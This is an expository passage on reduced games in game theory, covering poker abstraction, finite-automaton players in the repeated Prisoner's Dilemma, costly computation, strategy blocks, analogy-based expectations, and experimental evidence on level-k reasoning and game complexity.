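When all the cards are out, a method that ignores history describes a hand only by how many of the opponent's 990 possible hands it would beat, tie or lose to. This groups billions of situations into 20,687 kinds. A hand that was strong from the start and one that was weak until the last card may have the same chance of beating a random hand, but a player who remembers the difference can play them differently.

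Fu and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring history on a smaller game with three betting rounds. In the last round, including history raised the number of kinds of hand from 3,957 to 51,228, close to the 62,020 that remain if we merge only hands that are identical except for the names of their suits. Strategies that ignored history were clearly more exploitable, while those that included it did almost as well as strategies that lost no information. Both results held whether the abstract opponent saw everything or had the same limits as the player.

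The strategies that included history also used many more groups, which could explain part of their advantage. *KrwEmd* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares methods with equal numbers of groups. Its algorithm describes each hand by its chances of winning in the current and earlier rounds, then groups hands with similar descriptions. It measures the difference between two descriptions by how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. In the same test game, this method beat the leading one when both used the same number of groups, so what a player remembers matters as well as the number of groups.

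Some newer programs train neural networks that take the cards as input and improve through play, so nobody has to group similar hands beforehand. Fu and colleagues judged in 2025 that these programs had made progress but had not surpassed Libratus. They suggested that one reason is that such a network has to learn which hands are alike and how to play them at the same time, using only the results of play.

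## How do models of limited reasoning use reduced games?

An equilibrium that exists only in the reduced game is an error for someone computing a solution, such as a poker strategy, because real opponents can still make a reply that the reduction removed. For someone modelling limited players, the same equilibrium may be the prediction. If the players never consider the removed reply, nobody will make it, and the reduced game is the one they are playing. Unlike the programmer, the modeller has to argue that the restriction describes the players.

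### Players with little memory

Suppose two people play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and both know the number of rounds. As before, each player gets 2 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. By the earlier argument about a known last round, both players defect in all ten rounds in every Nash equilibrium, so each ends up with 10 instead of the 20 they would get if both always cooperated.

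This conclusion depends on a huge set of strategies. A strategy chooses a move after every possible sequence of the opponent's earlier moves. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 such sequences, so each player has 2 to the power 1,023 strategies, a 308-digit number. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* keeps only the strategies that a small finite automaton could carry out. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Always cooperating takes one state. Cooperating until the opponent first defects, and then always defecting, takes two.

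Suppose the opponent uses that two-state machine. These are the totals over ten rounds for a player who cooperates up to some round and then defects until the end:

| First defection | Total payoff | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 20 | 1 |
| **Round 10** | 21 | 10 |
| **Round 9** | 20 | 9 |
| **Round 8** | 19 | 8 |

Only a defection in round 10 beats full cooperation, and it takes a machine with ten states. The opponent cooperates in every round, so the player's machine always receives the same signal and can count rounds only by moving to a new state each time. If it returned to an earlier state before defecting, it would repeat the same cooperating states forever. So if each player's machine must have between two and nine states, neither player can do better than 20, and it is an equilibrium for both to use the two-state machine. This equilibrium fails the general test in the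 unrestricted game, because the deleted strategy "cooperate nine times, then defect" earns 21.

A tighter or looser limit on states can prevent cooperation. With one state each, the players can only always cooperate or always defect, and defecting is dominant. With 1,023 states each, a machine can give every sequence of opposing moves its own state, so the limit rules out no strategies and the players always defect in equilibrium. The largest limit that allows cooperation also depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 3.5, defecting from round 9 would give a total of 20.5, and the two-state machines would be in equilibrium only with limits of eight states or fewer.

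In longer games, players can cooperate in equilibrium even when they have far more memory than they need to count the rounds. Neyman showed this in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) for memory limits between a small root and a large power of the number of rounds. For example, if there are *T* rounds and both players' limits lie between *T* to the power 1/10 and *T* to the power 10, then for large enough *T* there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 0.1 of the payoff from full cooperation.

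A machine with that many states could easily count to the last round, so something else has to use up its memory. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the usual method as "exhausting" the machine. The equilibrium requires the players to follow a pattern of moves so complicated that it takes up all their states, leaving none for counting. The paper considers this the main drawback of the approach. It is a serious drawback in a model of people, who presumably have reasons to cooperate other than an elaborate opening filling their memory. The ten-round example with a few states is more natural, but it covers only machines with fewer states than the game has rounds.

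In zero-sum games, memory limits matter only if they are very unequal. Suppose two machines play Matching Pennies forever. If player 1's machine has *n* states, player 1 can choose a sequence of *n* moves by coin toss before the game and repeat it throughout. With 20 states, there are about a million such sequences. Player 2's machine, with *m* states, can hold at most *m* different predictions of the next *n* moves, and the chance that a given prediction is right much more than half the time shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. Neyman reports Ben-Porath's theorem that the value stays close to 0 as long as *m* grows more slowly than any exponential function of *n*. If *m* grows like 3ⁿ, player 2 can eventually identify the sequence, and the value falls towards −1.

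### When every state has a cost

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the same kind of machine but reached nearly the opposite conclusion about cooperation. (This is Ariel Rubinstein, not the Rubinstein cited earlier on computing approximate equilibria.) The game has no last round, and the players may use machines of any finite size. They care first about their average payoff per round and break ties by preferring the machine with fewer states. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1.

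If both players use the two-state machine that punishes defection for ever, neither defects, so neither machine enters its punishing state. Each player can drop that state and keep the average payoff of 2 with a smaller machine. But a machine without the punishing state always cooperates, so the opponent would then defect every time. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, fails for the same reason.

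A threat can last only if the machine uses the threatening state in the ordinary course of play. Two players can manage this by taking turns:

- Player 1's machine starts in a state that defects. It moves to its second state only if player 2 cooperates.
- In the second state it cooperates once, and then returns to the first whatever player 2 does.
- Player 2's machine has the same two states but starts in the one that cooperates.

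Each player alternately gets 3 and −1, an average of 1 per round. If player 2 refuses to cooperate on their turn, player 1 keeps defecting and player 2 gets 0 per round. Neither player can average 1 with a single state, so neither can use fewer states.

Rubinstein requires that neither player would want to change machines at any point in the game. Without this condition, some cooperation is possible. For example, both machines could defect in the first round and cooperate afterwards, returning to the first state whenever the opponent defects. Each player needs the defecting state for the first round but could drop it after that. With the condition, players in the long run either defect in every round or take turns exploiting each other, and no equilibrium gives both an average of 2. Rubinstein compares the result to institutions and human abilities that decay without regular use.

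### A price on thinking

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) let computation in general reduce a player's payoff. A player chooses a program instead of a strategy, and the payoff depends on the outcome of the game and on the computation the program uses. This shrinks the game indirectly, since players ignore any strategy whose benefit is smaller than the payoff lost to computing it.

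A game in which computation is costly may have no equilibrium. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Always making the same move is free, but choosing at random costs 0.1. If a player chose at random in equilibrium, at least one of the moves in the mixture would earn as much on average as the mixture, so the player could always make that move and save 0.1. Therefore neither player randomizes in equilibrium. But if both always make the same move, at least one of them can win by switching to another. Nash's theorem does not apply because it assumes that mixing costs nothing. Halpern and Pass give conditions that guarantee an equilibrium. In this example, making randomization free restores the usual equilibrium.

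If computation reduces players' payoffs, they may also cooperate over a known number of rounds. Suppose two players use tit-for-tat in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The best reply is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 21 instead of 20. If keeping track of the round number reduces a player's payoff by more than 1 in total, defecting in the last round is no longer worthwhile. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), an earlier version of Halpern and Pass's work, gives this kind of argument for why tit-for-tat can be an equilibrium. The reduction must apply to counting rounds but not to remembering the opponent's last move. Otherwise a player could gain by always cooperating, and the opponent would exploit that, as in Rubinstein's model.

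If no program costs more than *c*, any equilibrium of the priced game is a *c*-equilibrium of the original, because a switch that gained more than *c* would still be profitable after the program's cost. In the ten-round game, the cooperating players each earn 20, twice as much as in the exact equilibrium, and could gain only 1 more by switching. Small costs can thus change the predicted behaviour completely while keeping the players close to best replies.

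Forgetting can be rational when the effort of reasoning is subtracted from a player's payoff. If remembering the earlier rounds of a poker hand would win a player 0.03 more per hand but take effort valued at 0.05, the player does better to forget them. Kroer and Sandholm credit Halpern and Pass with this point and compare it to poker programs that forget earlier rounds. However, the designer of such a program decides what it will forget before the game, while a player in Halpern and Pass's model forgets because remembering isn't worth the effort.

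### Strategies that custom leaves out

People may also ignore strategies because nobody around them uses them. In that case we should ask whether anyone who noticed one of these strategies would want to use it.

A block is a restricted game that represents a custom, in which players normally consider only the strategies in the block. *Strategy subsets closed under rational behavior*, by Basu and Weibull, gives the strictest test. A block is closed under rational behaviour if it contains every best reply to every mixture that the others could play within it. For the two friends who want to meet, "both go to the station" is a closed block, because a friend who expects the other at the station has no other best reply. So is "both go to the café". Every equilibrium of a closed block is an equilibrium of the whole game, because all the best replies to it are inside the block and it therefore passes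 the general test.

The whole game is always closed, so the interesting blocks are the minimal ones, which contain no smaller closed block. *Algorithms for Closed Under Rational Behavior (CURB) Sets* (2014) gives fast methods for finding them in two-player games. For the two friends, the minimal blocks are the two meeting places. The mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random and often miss each other, lies in neither block, so it cannot be a custom.

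Closure can demand too much. Wikman (2021), in *Nash blocks*, gives this game:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 5, 0 | −3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the block with rows U and M and columns L and C, the only equilibrium has player 1 using U a quarter of the time and player 2 using each column half the time, and both get 2.5. Player 1 would get only ½ × 5 + ½ × (−3) = 1 from B, and player 2 would get 0 from R, so the equilibrium passes the general test. But the block is not closed, because if player 2 always chose L, player 1 would prefer B. To close it, we would have to add B and then R, player 2's best reply to B, and that gives back the whole game.

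A custom that limits players to a block of strategies only has to hold up against play that actually occurs. Wikman therefore requires only that the block contain every best reply to each of its own equilibria, and calls it a Nash block. An analyst can build one by starting from any block and finding all its equilibria. If an outside strategy does at least as well against one of them as the strategies in use, the analyst adds it and repeats the search until no such strategy remains. Double oracle works similarly, but it checks only one equilibrium per round and does not add strategies that merely tie.

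*Tenable Strategy Blocks and Settled Equilibria* (Myerson and Weibull, 2015) explicitly models the people who follow a custom. Each role in the game has a large population, and someone drawn at random from it plays that role. Almost everyone considers only the conventional strategies, which form a block, and a few people consider some other set. A block is coarsely tenable if, whenever play in these populations is in equilibrium, each player has a strategy in the block that does at least as well as any outside it, whatever sets the few unconventional people consider. Myerson and Weibull prove that the equilibria of a coarsely tenable block are exactly the equilibria of the whole game that use only strategies in the block.

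Their weaker version, fine tenability, assumes that unconventional people are much more likely to consider a larger set of strategies than a smaller one. Some equilibria of a finely tenable block may then not be equilibria of the whole game. In one example, two players each choose left or right, and each gets 1 if they match. If player 1 goes left and player 2 goes right, they play Matching Pennies for 2 units. If player 1 goes right and player 2 goes left, both get 0.

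| | Left | Right, then heads | Right, then tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left, then heads** | 1, 1 | 2, −2 | −2, 2 |
| **Left, then tails** | 1, 1 | −2, 2 | 2, −2 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The custom "both go left" is a block made up of the first two rows and the first column. Every payoff in it is 1, so any mixture of the two rows is an equilibrium of the block. In the whole game, if player 1 always planned heads, player 2 could go right, show tails and get 2. A mixture is therefore an equilibrium of the whole game only if player 1 plans heads between a quarter and three quarters of the time. The block is finely tenable because the few people who consider every strategy would exploit a bias in player 1's plans, which makes the opposite plan better for player 1.

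The next table lists the four tests from strictest to weakest.

| Kind of block | What it must contain | Which of its equilibria are equilibria of the whole game |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed under rational behaviour** | Every best reply to any play within the block | All |
| **Nash block** | Every best reply to each equilibrium of the block | All |
| **Coarsely tenable** | A best reply to equilibrium play when almost everyone follows the custom | All |
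| **Finely tenable** | The same, if unconventional people mostly consider more strategies, not fewer | At least one |

These models use the reduced game to choose among the true equilibria, so the first three kinds of block never predict a false one. But the models treat dominated strategies differently than a solver does. Wikman gives a game in which a minimal Nash block contains a strictly dominated column, because the column that dominates it lies outside the block. Deleting the dominated column doesn't change the equilibria of the whole game, but it gives the block an equilibrium to which the best reply lies outside the block. The block is then no longer one of the two customs that Wikman's theory predicts. An analyst who wants only customs that survive such deletions can remove strictly dominated strategies first and then look for minimal blocks.

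### Treating different situations alike

Players may know all their options but have only a rough idea of what others will do. In *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, Jehiel (2026) argues that in complex environments nobody can gather enough evidence about how others behave in every situation. People are more likely to rely on summary figures, such as how often opponents cooperate overall.

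*Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium* (Jehiel, 2005) defines a solution concept in which each player sorts the positions where an opponent moves into analogy classes and expects the opponent to behave the same way throughout a class. That expectation must equal the opponent's true average behaviour in the class, and each player must choose a best reply to their own expectations. Unlike poker abstraction, which merges the positions where a player acts, this approach simplifies only the player's expectations about the opponent, so the player can still act differently at every position.

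Jehiel applies the concept to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end it. In a version with six moves, Ann and Bob start with 1 unit each. The player to move can take, which ends the game, or pass, which lowers that player's total by 1 and raises the other's by 3.

| Move | Player to move | Payoffs to Ann and Bob from taking |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Ann | 1, 1 |
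| **2** | Bob | 0, 4 |
| **3** | Ann | 3, 3 |
| **4** | Bob | 2, 6 |
| **5** | Ann | 5, 5 |
| **6** | Bob | 4, 8 |

If nobody takes, each gets 7, so Bob would take at move 6 to get 8. Ann, expecting this, would take at move 5, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier move. The usual prediction is therefore that Ann takes at once and each gets 1.

Now suppose each player puts all the other's moves into a single class. There is an equilibrium in which both pass until move 6, where Bob takes:

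- Bob passes at two of his three moves, so Ann expects him to pass with probability 2/3 each time. At move 5 she can take 5 or pass, which she expects to give her ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 7 = 6, so she passes. Passing is worth about 4.7 to her at move 3 and 3.1 at move 1, more than the 3 and 1 she could take.
- Ann always passes, and Bob expects her to. He passes at moves 2 and 4 because he will be able to take 8 at move 6.

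Ann's expectation is right on average but wrong at every move. She ends with 4, although she could have had 5 by taking at move 5. This is a false equilibrium in the original game, and Jehiel offers such outcomes as an explanation for why people pass for so long. Both players do better than under the usual prediction. Taking at once is also an equilibrium of the model, because players who expect each other always to take will take themselves.

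The same idea applies when opponents have private information. A buyer who puts all sellers in one class may know how often sellers accept a given price without realizing that owners of bad cars accept it more readily. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) shows that analogy-based expectations are a special case of a broader theory, in which players hold mistaken models of the world and settle on the beliefs within those models that best fit what they observe.

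### Who chooses the restriction?

The main objection to all these models is that the modeller chooses the restriction and can therefore produce almost any outcome. For example, Neyman studies repeated games between automata with a limited number of states. He proves that if the limits grow with the length of the game, but neither is exponentially larger than the other or than the number of rounds, the equilibrium payoffs of the finitely repeated game approach all those of the infinitely repeated one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0, these include every pair of average payoffs that the players can reach together and that gives each at least 1. Both could get 2, both could get 1, or one could get 1 and the other 2.5.

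When each state of a player's machine has a cost, small changes in the assumptions can shrink or widen the range of equilibrium payoffs. According to *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026), Banks and Sundaram found in 1990 that players defect in every round if the complexity of a machine also includes the transitions between its states. Hernández and Solan prove in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2014) that the full range of payoffs returns if memory is costly but players may choose their machines at random.

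| What the modeller assumes | Equilibrium behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|
| **A limit on states (Neyman)** | Almost anything that gives each player at least the payoff from mutual defection |
| **A cost for states (Rubinstein)** | Constant defection or taking turns |
| **A cost for states and transitions (Banks and Sundaram)** | Constant defection |
| **A cost for memory, with random choice of machine (Hernández and Solan)** | Almost anything, as under a limit |

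Rubinstein acknowledged this weakness, calling his measure of complexity "fairly naive" and his kind of model "somewhat artificial", but he preferred such models to waiting for a satisfactory description of how people decide. His later book, *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1997), ends with a critique of his methodology by Herbert Simon, who coined the term "bounded rationality", and Rubinstein's response. According to a review of the book, Simon saw bounded rationality as a reason to study how actual people choose, while Rubinstein used formal models to explore what follows from relaxing standard assumptions. A range of outcomes is useful for exploration because it shows which assumptions matter, but the objection still applies to prediction until the restriction is based on something other than the modeller's taste.

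One reply is to derive the restriction from the game, as the theory of blocks does. A custom must be one that nobody wants to leave, so the modeller can't drop a strategy just because it is inconvenient. The modeller still has some freedom, since even the two friends' game has two minimal blocks, and the theory does not determine which custom will develop.

Jehiel and Weber (2025) study games in which both players move once. They fix the number of analogy classes and assume that players sort situations to minimise their errors in predicting the opponent. The classes and the players' behaviour therefore depend on each other. In some environments several ways of sorting are self-confirming, so people in the same game may hold different beliefs. In others no single way of sorting is stable, and players must mix between several.

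The modeller still chooses the number of classes, and that choice can decide the result. If we apply the same principle to the centipede game and allow Ann two classes, she will put Bob's last move in a class of its own, predict him perfectly, and take at move 5. The long run of passes then starts to unravel. *Machine-Learning to Trust* (2025) lets the number of classes vary and weighs it against prediction error in a game of trust. With one class, Ann's average squared error is 2/9, or about 0.22, so she would keep a single class only if the penalty for adding a second were larger than that. If Bob had ten moves and took only at the last, the error would be 0.09, so a much smaller penalty would be enough. This makes the coarse reasoning easier to defend in long games, where it also has the largest effect.

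A third group of replies concerns which restrictions benefit players. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) selects analogy classes by the actual payoffs they yield in equilibrium. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020) finds that coarse thinkers can sustain more cooperation and can coexist with fully rational players who earn the same payoffs. In the six-move centipede game, two coarse players get 4 and 8, while two rational players get 1 each. Coarse reasoning can therefore survive even if more detailed reasoning takes no extra effort.

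A restriction that players choose for themselves may support a false equilibrium only if their opponents know about it. In *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022), players decide which payoffs to treat as equal. This can help them if opponents observe the choice and respond to it, much as a seller gains from a contract that rules out bad service. If opponents almost never observe it, only the Nash equilibria of the original game remain. A limit that players cannot lift, such as a shortage of memory, does not need to be observed. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a false equilibrium can hold simply because neither player has a tenth memory state.

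## Do people simplify games, and does it change how they play?

Formal models of limited players assume a particular simplification and derive its consequences. Experiments can show which simplifications people actually make. Most experiments use small payoff tables and pay players real money but give them no feedback between games, so the choices show how people reason about a game that is new to them.

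### How many rounds of deletion people manage

In this game, player 1's payoff comes first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 90, 20 | 20, 40 |
| **M** | 40, 30 | 50, 50 |
| **B** | 30, 90 | 10, 10 |

T strictly dominates B. Once we delete B, R dominates L, and player 1's best reply to R is M. Player 1 therefore needs three rounds of deletion to find the equilibrium strategy, and player 2 needs two.

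Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2000), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, gave 18 small games to University of Arizona students who had never studied game theory. Many of the games could be solved by deletion. A computer hid the payoffs in boxes, which players opened one at a time with a mouse, and recorded which boxes each player opened. Players were paid for one game drawn at random, at 40 cents a point, and earned about $21 on average. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the equilibrium. It combines these players with a second group, who saw all the payoffs at once and made similar choices.

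| What the player needed | 72 untrained players | 12 trained players |
|---|---|---|
| **One round of deletion** | 89% | 100% |
| **Two rounds** | 66% | 96% |
| **Three rounds** | 15% | 88% |
| **No single strategy dominates another, two strategies to choose from** | 51% | 92% |
| **No single strategy dominates another, three strategies to choose from** | 22% | 92% |

The players who needed three rounds had three strategies, so choosing at random would have produced the equilibrium strategy 33% of the time. They chose it only 15% of the time, so they must have been reasoning their way to other strategies.

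The trained players had about 45 minutes of instruction in game theory and earned money only for finding equilibria. Their results suggest that people can do this, although more than half of the recruits for this group failed the test on the material and never played.

For a 2019 paper, Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang collected similar data online, using 200 games with three strategies per player and random payoffs. Alon, Rudov and Yariv analysed these data in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*. Players often chose equilibrium strategies when they needed one or two rounds of eliminating dominated strategies, but much less often when they needed three or more. Larger random games usually need many more rounds, so people are unlikely to solve them this way.

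### Level-k reasoning

A common explanation is that people think only a step or two ahead. In the level-k model, a level-0 player chooses without thinking about the opponent, usually at random. A level-1 player makes a best reply to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on.

In the game above, a level-1 player 1 treats L and R as equally likely. T then earns 55 on average, M earns 45 and B earns 20, so this player chooses T. A level-1 player 2 averages about 47 from L and 33 from R, so chooses L. A level-2 player 1 expects L and also chooses T. Player 1 must reach level 3 to expect R and choose M. If most people are at level 1 or 2, few will choose M, the equilibrium strategy.

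Level-*k* players can appear to delete dominated strategies without ever searching for them. A level-1 player chooses a best reply to level-0 play, and a strictly dominated strategy is never a best reply, so the choice survives one round of deletion. A level-2 player best-replies to that choice, so the level-2 choice survives two rounds. In general, a level-*k* player's choice survives *k* rounds.

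This may explain how people avoid strategies that only a mixture dominates, which should be hard to spot. In some of the Arizona games, a mixture dominated one of a player's three strategies but no single strategy did. Players chose the dominated strategy 10% of the time when payoffs were hidden and 4% when they were visible, about as often as they chose strategies that a single strategy dominated.

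The record of which boxes players opened helps to separate deletion from level-k reasoning. Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared nine possible rules of play, one of which deletes the opponent's dominated strategies once and treats the rest as equally likely. This rule was among the most common when judged by choices alone. But it requires players to compare the opponent's payoffs in a particular way, and the boxes they opened didn't match that pattern well. When the researchers took the boxes into account, level 1 and level 2 each described nearly half of the players. The exact shares depend on their model of how people look up information.

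A level-1 player doesn't need the opponent's payoffs. In effect, this player has reduced the game to a one-person decision in an unpredictable environment.

### Strategies that nobody should play

Deleting a strictly dominated strategy cannot change a game's equilibria, but it can change what level-k players do. If we remove B from the game above, a level-1 player 2 averages 25 from L and 45 from R, and switches to R. A level-2 player 1 then switches from T to M.

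In *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games* (1990), Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross found evidence of such effects in coordination games, which have several equilibria that all the players rank in the same order. Players reached an equilibrium, but not always the best one, and which one they reached depended partly on what a player would earn if the opponent used a dominated strategy. In an earlier version, Ross, Cooper and colleagues (1987) suggested that players at first think the opponent might cooperate, even if cooperating is dominated.

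The following game, which is not one of theirs, shows how this can work:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 8, 0 |
| **B** | 2, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 8 | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |

A strictly dominates C, the cooperative strategy. Without C, both playing A is an equilibrium, and both playing B is a better one. Suppose a player thinks the opponent will use C with probability *r*, and will otherwise use A or B with equal probability. Then A earns 3 + 5*r* on average and B earns 3.5(1 − *r*), so B is better only if *r* is below 1/17, or about 6%. Raising B's payoff against C from 0 to 9 leaves C dominated and the equilibria unchanged, but makes B better for every *r*.

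A player can reasonably allow for more than a 6% chance of C, because players in the Arizona experiment who had a dominant strategy chose something else 11% of the time.

Adding a useless strategy can have a similar effect. *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Strategies* (Arad, Bachi and Maltz, 2023) describes two bus companies that each choose between an express line and a local line. If they choose differently, the express company earns 80 and the local one earns 60. If both run express, each earns 50, and if both run local, each earns 40. One company is then given a second local line, which either has the same payoffs as the first or earns slightly less whatever the other company does, making it strictly dominated.

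Arad and colleagues gave 238 students at Tel Aviv University games of this kind, four with two equilibria and four with one. Some students played the original games, and others played versions in which one player had an extra strategy. In the games with two equilibria, players were more likely to choose a strategy if the added one duplicated it or was dominated by it. Their opponents, whose own options had not changed, shifted towards the best reply. In the games with one equilibrium, the additions had no detectable effect. Arad and colleagues conclude that the extra strategy draws attention to one equilibrium and so helps players coordinate.

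The evidence is mixed. Guarnieri, Luzzati and Marchetti (2019), in *An experiment on coordination in a modified stag hunt game*, tested 388 students in Pisa. In their basic game, a safe option always pays 4, while a risky option pays 7 if both players choose it and 1 otherwise. A larger version adds a dominated third option, and the safe option pays 8 against an opponent who uses it. A level-1 player, who assumes the opponent chooses at random, expects an average of 4 from either option in the basic game. In the larger game, the safe option averages 5.3 and the risky one 3, so level-1 players should all choose the safe option.

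In the first round, however, 37% of students chose the risky option in the basic game and 44% in the larger one, a difference that could easily be chance. After the students switched games, the share choosing the risky option fell from 37% to 19% among those who gained the dominated option and rose from 44% to 54% among those who lost it. The first round is the better test, because in the second round students may have been reacting to the change itself.

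These results matter for agreements such as the one between the two countries that want the same desert, which are based on the assumption that representatives play the same way after strictly dominated strategies are deleted. That assumption looks reasonable for people in games with a single equilibrium that takes only a round or two to find, but it is doubtful in games with several equilibria, such as the countries' game.

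The other assumption in that argument, that people play alike in games that differ only in names and payoff scales, has more support. The Arizona games included pairs that differed only in which player had which role and in a small amount added to every payoff. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found no significant differences in behaviour within these pairs. However, their samples were too small to detect subtle differences, and all the games had a single equilibrium in pure strategies.

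### Replacing the game with a simpler one

People may also misunderstand the game they are in. Devetag and Warglien (2008), in *Playing the wrong game*, studied how well people keep track of two players' preferences at once. They used four games with two strategies per player. The players rank the four outcomes the same way in the coordination game and in opposite ways in the game of pure conflict. Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma mix common and opposed interests. In Chicken, each player does best by being aggressive while the other gives way, but both do worst if neither gives way.

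In the first experiment, 70 students in Italy had to choose four squares whose sizes and shades of grey matched two given orderings. The orderings had the same structure as the players' preferences in one of the games. In the second, 68 students did the same task knowing that shade stood for their own payoff and size for the opponent's. They then played each game from the picture they had built, but the researchers calculated their earnings from the correct game.

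The table lists player 2's payoffs in order from player 1's best outcome to worst, where 4 is best. The last two columns give the percentage of students who built the game correctly.

| Game | Player 2's payoffs | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordination** | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 94% | 87% |
| **Pure conflict** | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 77% | 78% |
| **Chicken** | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 66% | 66% |
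| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 44% | 51% |

We can see why the Prisoner's Dilemma is hard by drawing an arc from each of player 2's payoffs to the next lower one. In Chicken, the arcs from 4 to 3, 3 to 2 and 2 to 1 never cross, so a person can break the ordering into parts that fit inside one another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the arcs from 4 to 3 and from 2 to 1 cross, so the person has to hold the whole ordering in mind. Students who could repeat more digits, a measure of short-term memory, tended to make fewer mistakes, though the correlation was modest.

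Most mistakes made the game simpler. Devetag and Warglien analysed 23 wrong versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that students built in the second experiment. Fourteen were games of pure coordination or pure conflict, although only 2 of the 24 possible orderings have those structures. Twenty of the 23 students made a best reply in the game they had built. Cooperation is strictly dominated in the real game, so eliminating dominated strategies would remove it, but for seven of the eight students who chose it, it was a dominant or equilibrium strategy in their own version.

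Devetag and Warglien link this to the finding in negotiation research that bargainers often assume one side's gain must be the other's loss and so miss agreements that would benefit both. But the students in their experiments had to build each game from a description of its orderings, within two minutes in the second experiment, so people who can read a payoff table at their own pace may make fewer mistakes.

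How a game is presented also affects play. *Representation effects in the centipede game* (Crosetto and Mantovani, 2018) made the game's payoffs harder to read without changing them, and play moved further from the equilibrium in which the first player ends the game immediately. *Task complexity, equilibrium selection, and learning* (Ho and Weigelt) studied games in which each equilibrium divides a fixed sum differently. Measures of complexity, such as the number of options and the amount of reasoning about the opponent, helped predict which equilibrium players chose. Two strategically equivalent games can differ in complexity, so a reduction that preserves the equilibria can still change how people play.

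### Complexity across thousands of games

Small sets of hand-picked games may give a misleading picture, so Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) generated 1,208 games for *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. Each game had two strategies per player and payoffs from 1 to 50. They recruited 4,673 Americans online, who each played 20 games without feedback, making 93,460 choices in total. Each person could win a bonus of up to 50 cents.

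The researchers scored theories on a scale from 0%, for predicting no better than chance, to 100%, for predicting as well as a neural network trained on the same choices. Nash equilibrium scored 24%. A level-1 model scored 82% once it allowed for random error and a dislike of risk.

The model treats error as a matter of degree. A player chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−η × *d*))

where *d* is A's advantage in average payoff, adjusted for risk, and η measures how sharply the player responds to it. If *d* is 5, a player with η = 0.4 chooses A 88% of the time and a player with η = 0.1 only 62%.

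The 82% model uses the same η in every game. Zhu and colleagues raised the score to 97% by letting a neural network set η separately for each game, along with the error that players expect from their opponents and the mix of reasoning levels. A version that fixed everyone at level 2 and let only the two kinds of error vary reached 96%. Most of the improvement therefore came from accounting for the fact that some games are harder than others, even for people who reason the same number of steps.

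Zhu and colleagues built an index of complexity from the features that predicted more error. These features include the number of steps needed to find the equilibrium, how hard it is to weigh one strategy's advantages against another's, the size and spread of the payoffs, and how unequal the players' payoffs are. In more complex games, people's choices responded less to differences in average payoff.

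In a follow-up with 500 new games and 1,008 people, players took longer over games with a higher complexity index and were less sure that they had chosen well. The correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24, so the index accounts for about 5% of the variation in either measure. It is more useful for comparing groups of games than for predicting hesitation in a particular one.

### A simpler game or a mistake?

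Choices alone rarely show whether someone has solved a simplified game correctly or the full game badly. In Devetag and Warglien's second experiment, 32% of the students who built the Prisoner's Dilemma correctly cooperated, and 35% of those who built it wrongly chose the same strategy. Someone who saw only these choices would have no reason to think the two groups were playing different games. A model with a separate level of error for each game could fit both groups equally well, so the success of Zhu and colleagues' model doesn't rule out simplification.

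A player can choose the equilibrium strategy without reasoning fully about the game. *Distracting from Equilibrium* (Di Guida, Marchiori and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two games in which C2 is always better than C1 for player 2, so player 1 should choose R1.

| | First game: C1 | First game: C2 | Second game: C1 | Second game: C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
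| **R2** | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |

Some players look for an outcome that is good and equal for both. In the first game they choose R1, as would someone who had worked out the equilibrium. In the second they choose R2 and get 1 instead of 2. In an experiment with larger games, Di Guida and colleagues had people play against a payoff-maximizing program and told them the result after each game. When a simple rule led to the equilibrium choice, many players took their success as support for the rule. They learned to play the equilibrium less well than players in games where following the rule lowered their payoffs.

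Researchers can record what people look at, ask them to rebuild the game, and ask how sure they are. These methods give evidence that choices cannot, but each may also change how people think. For example, having to open boxes one at a time makes comparing payoffs more work.

A more basic limit is that the games were small. With two to four strategies, a player can consider every option, so we learn little from these experiments about which strategies people never think of when they have dozens, as the commuter with forty routes does. The stakes were also small. Zhu and colleagues' bonus of at most 50 cents gave people little reason to think hard. But the Arizona students could earn up to about $39 from the game that counted, and most still reasoned only one or two steps ahead.
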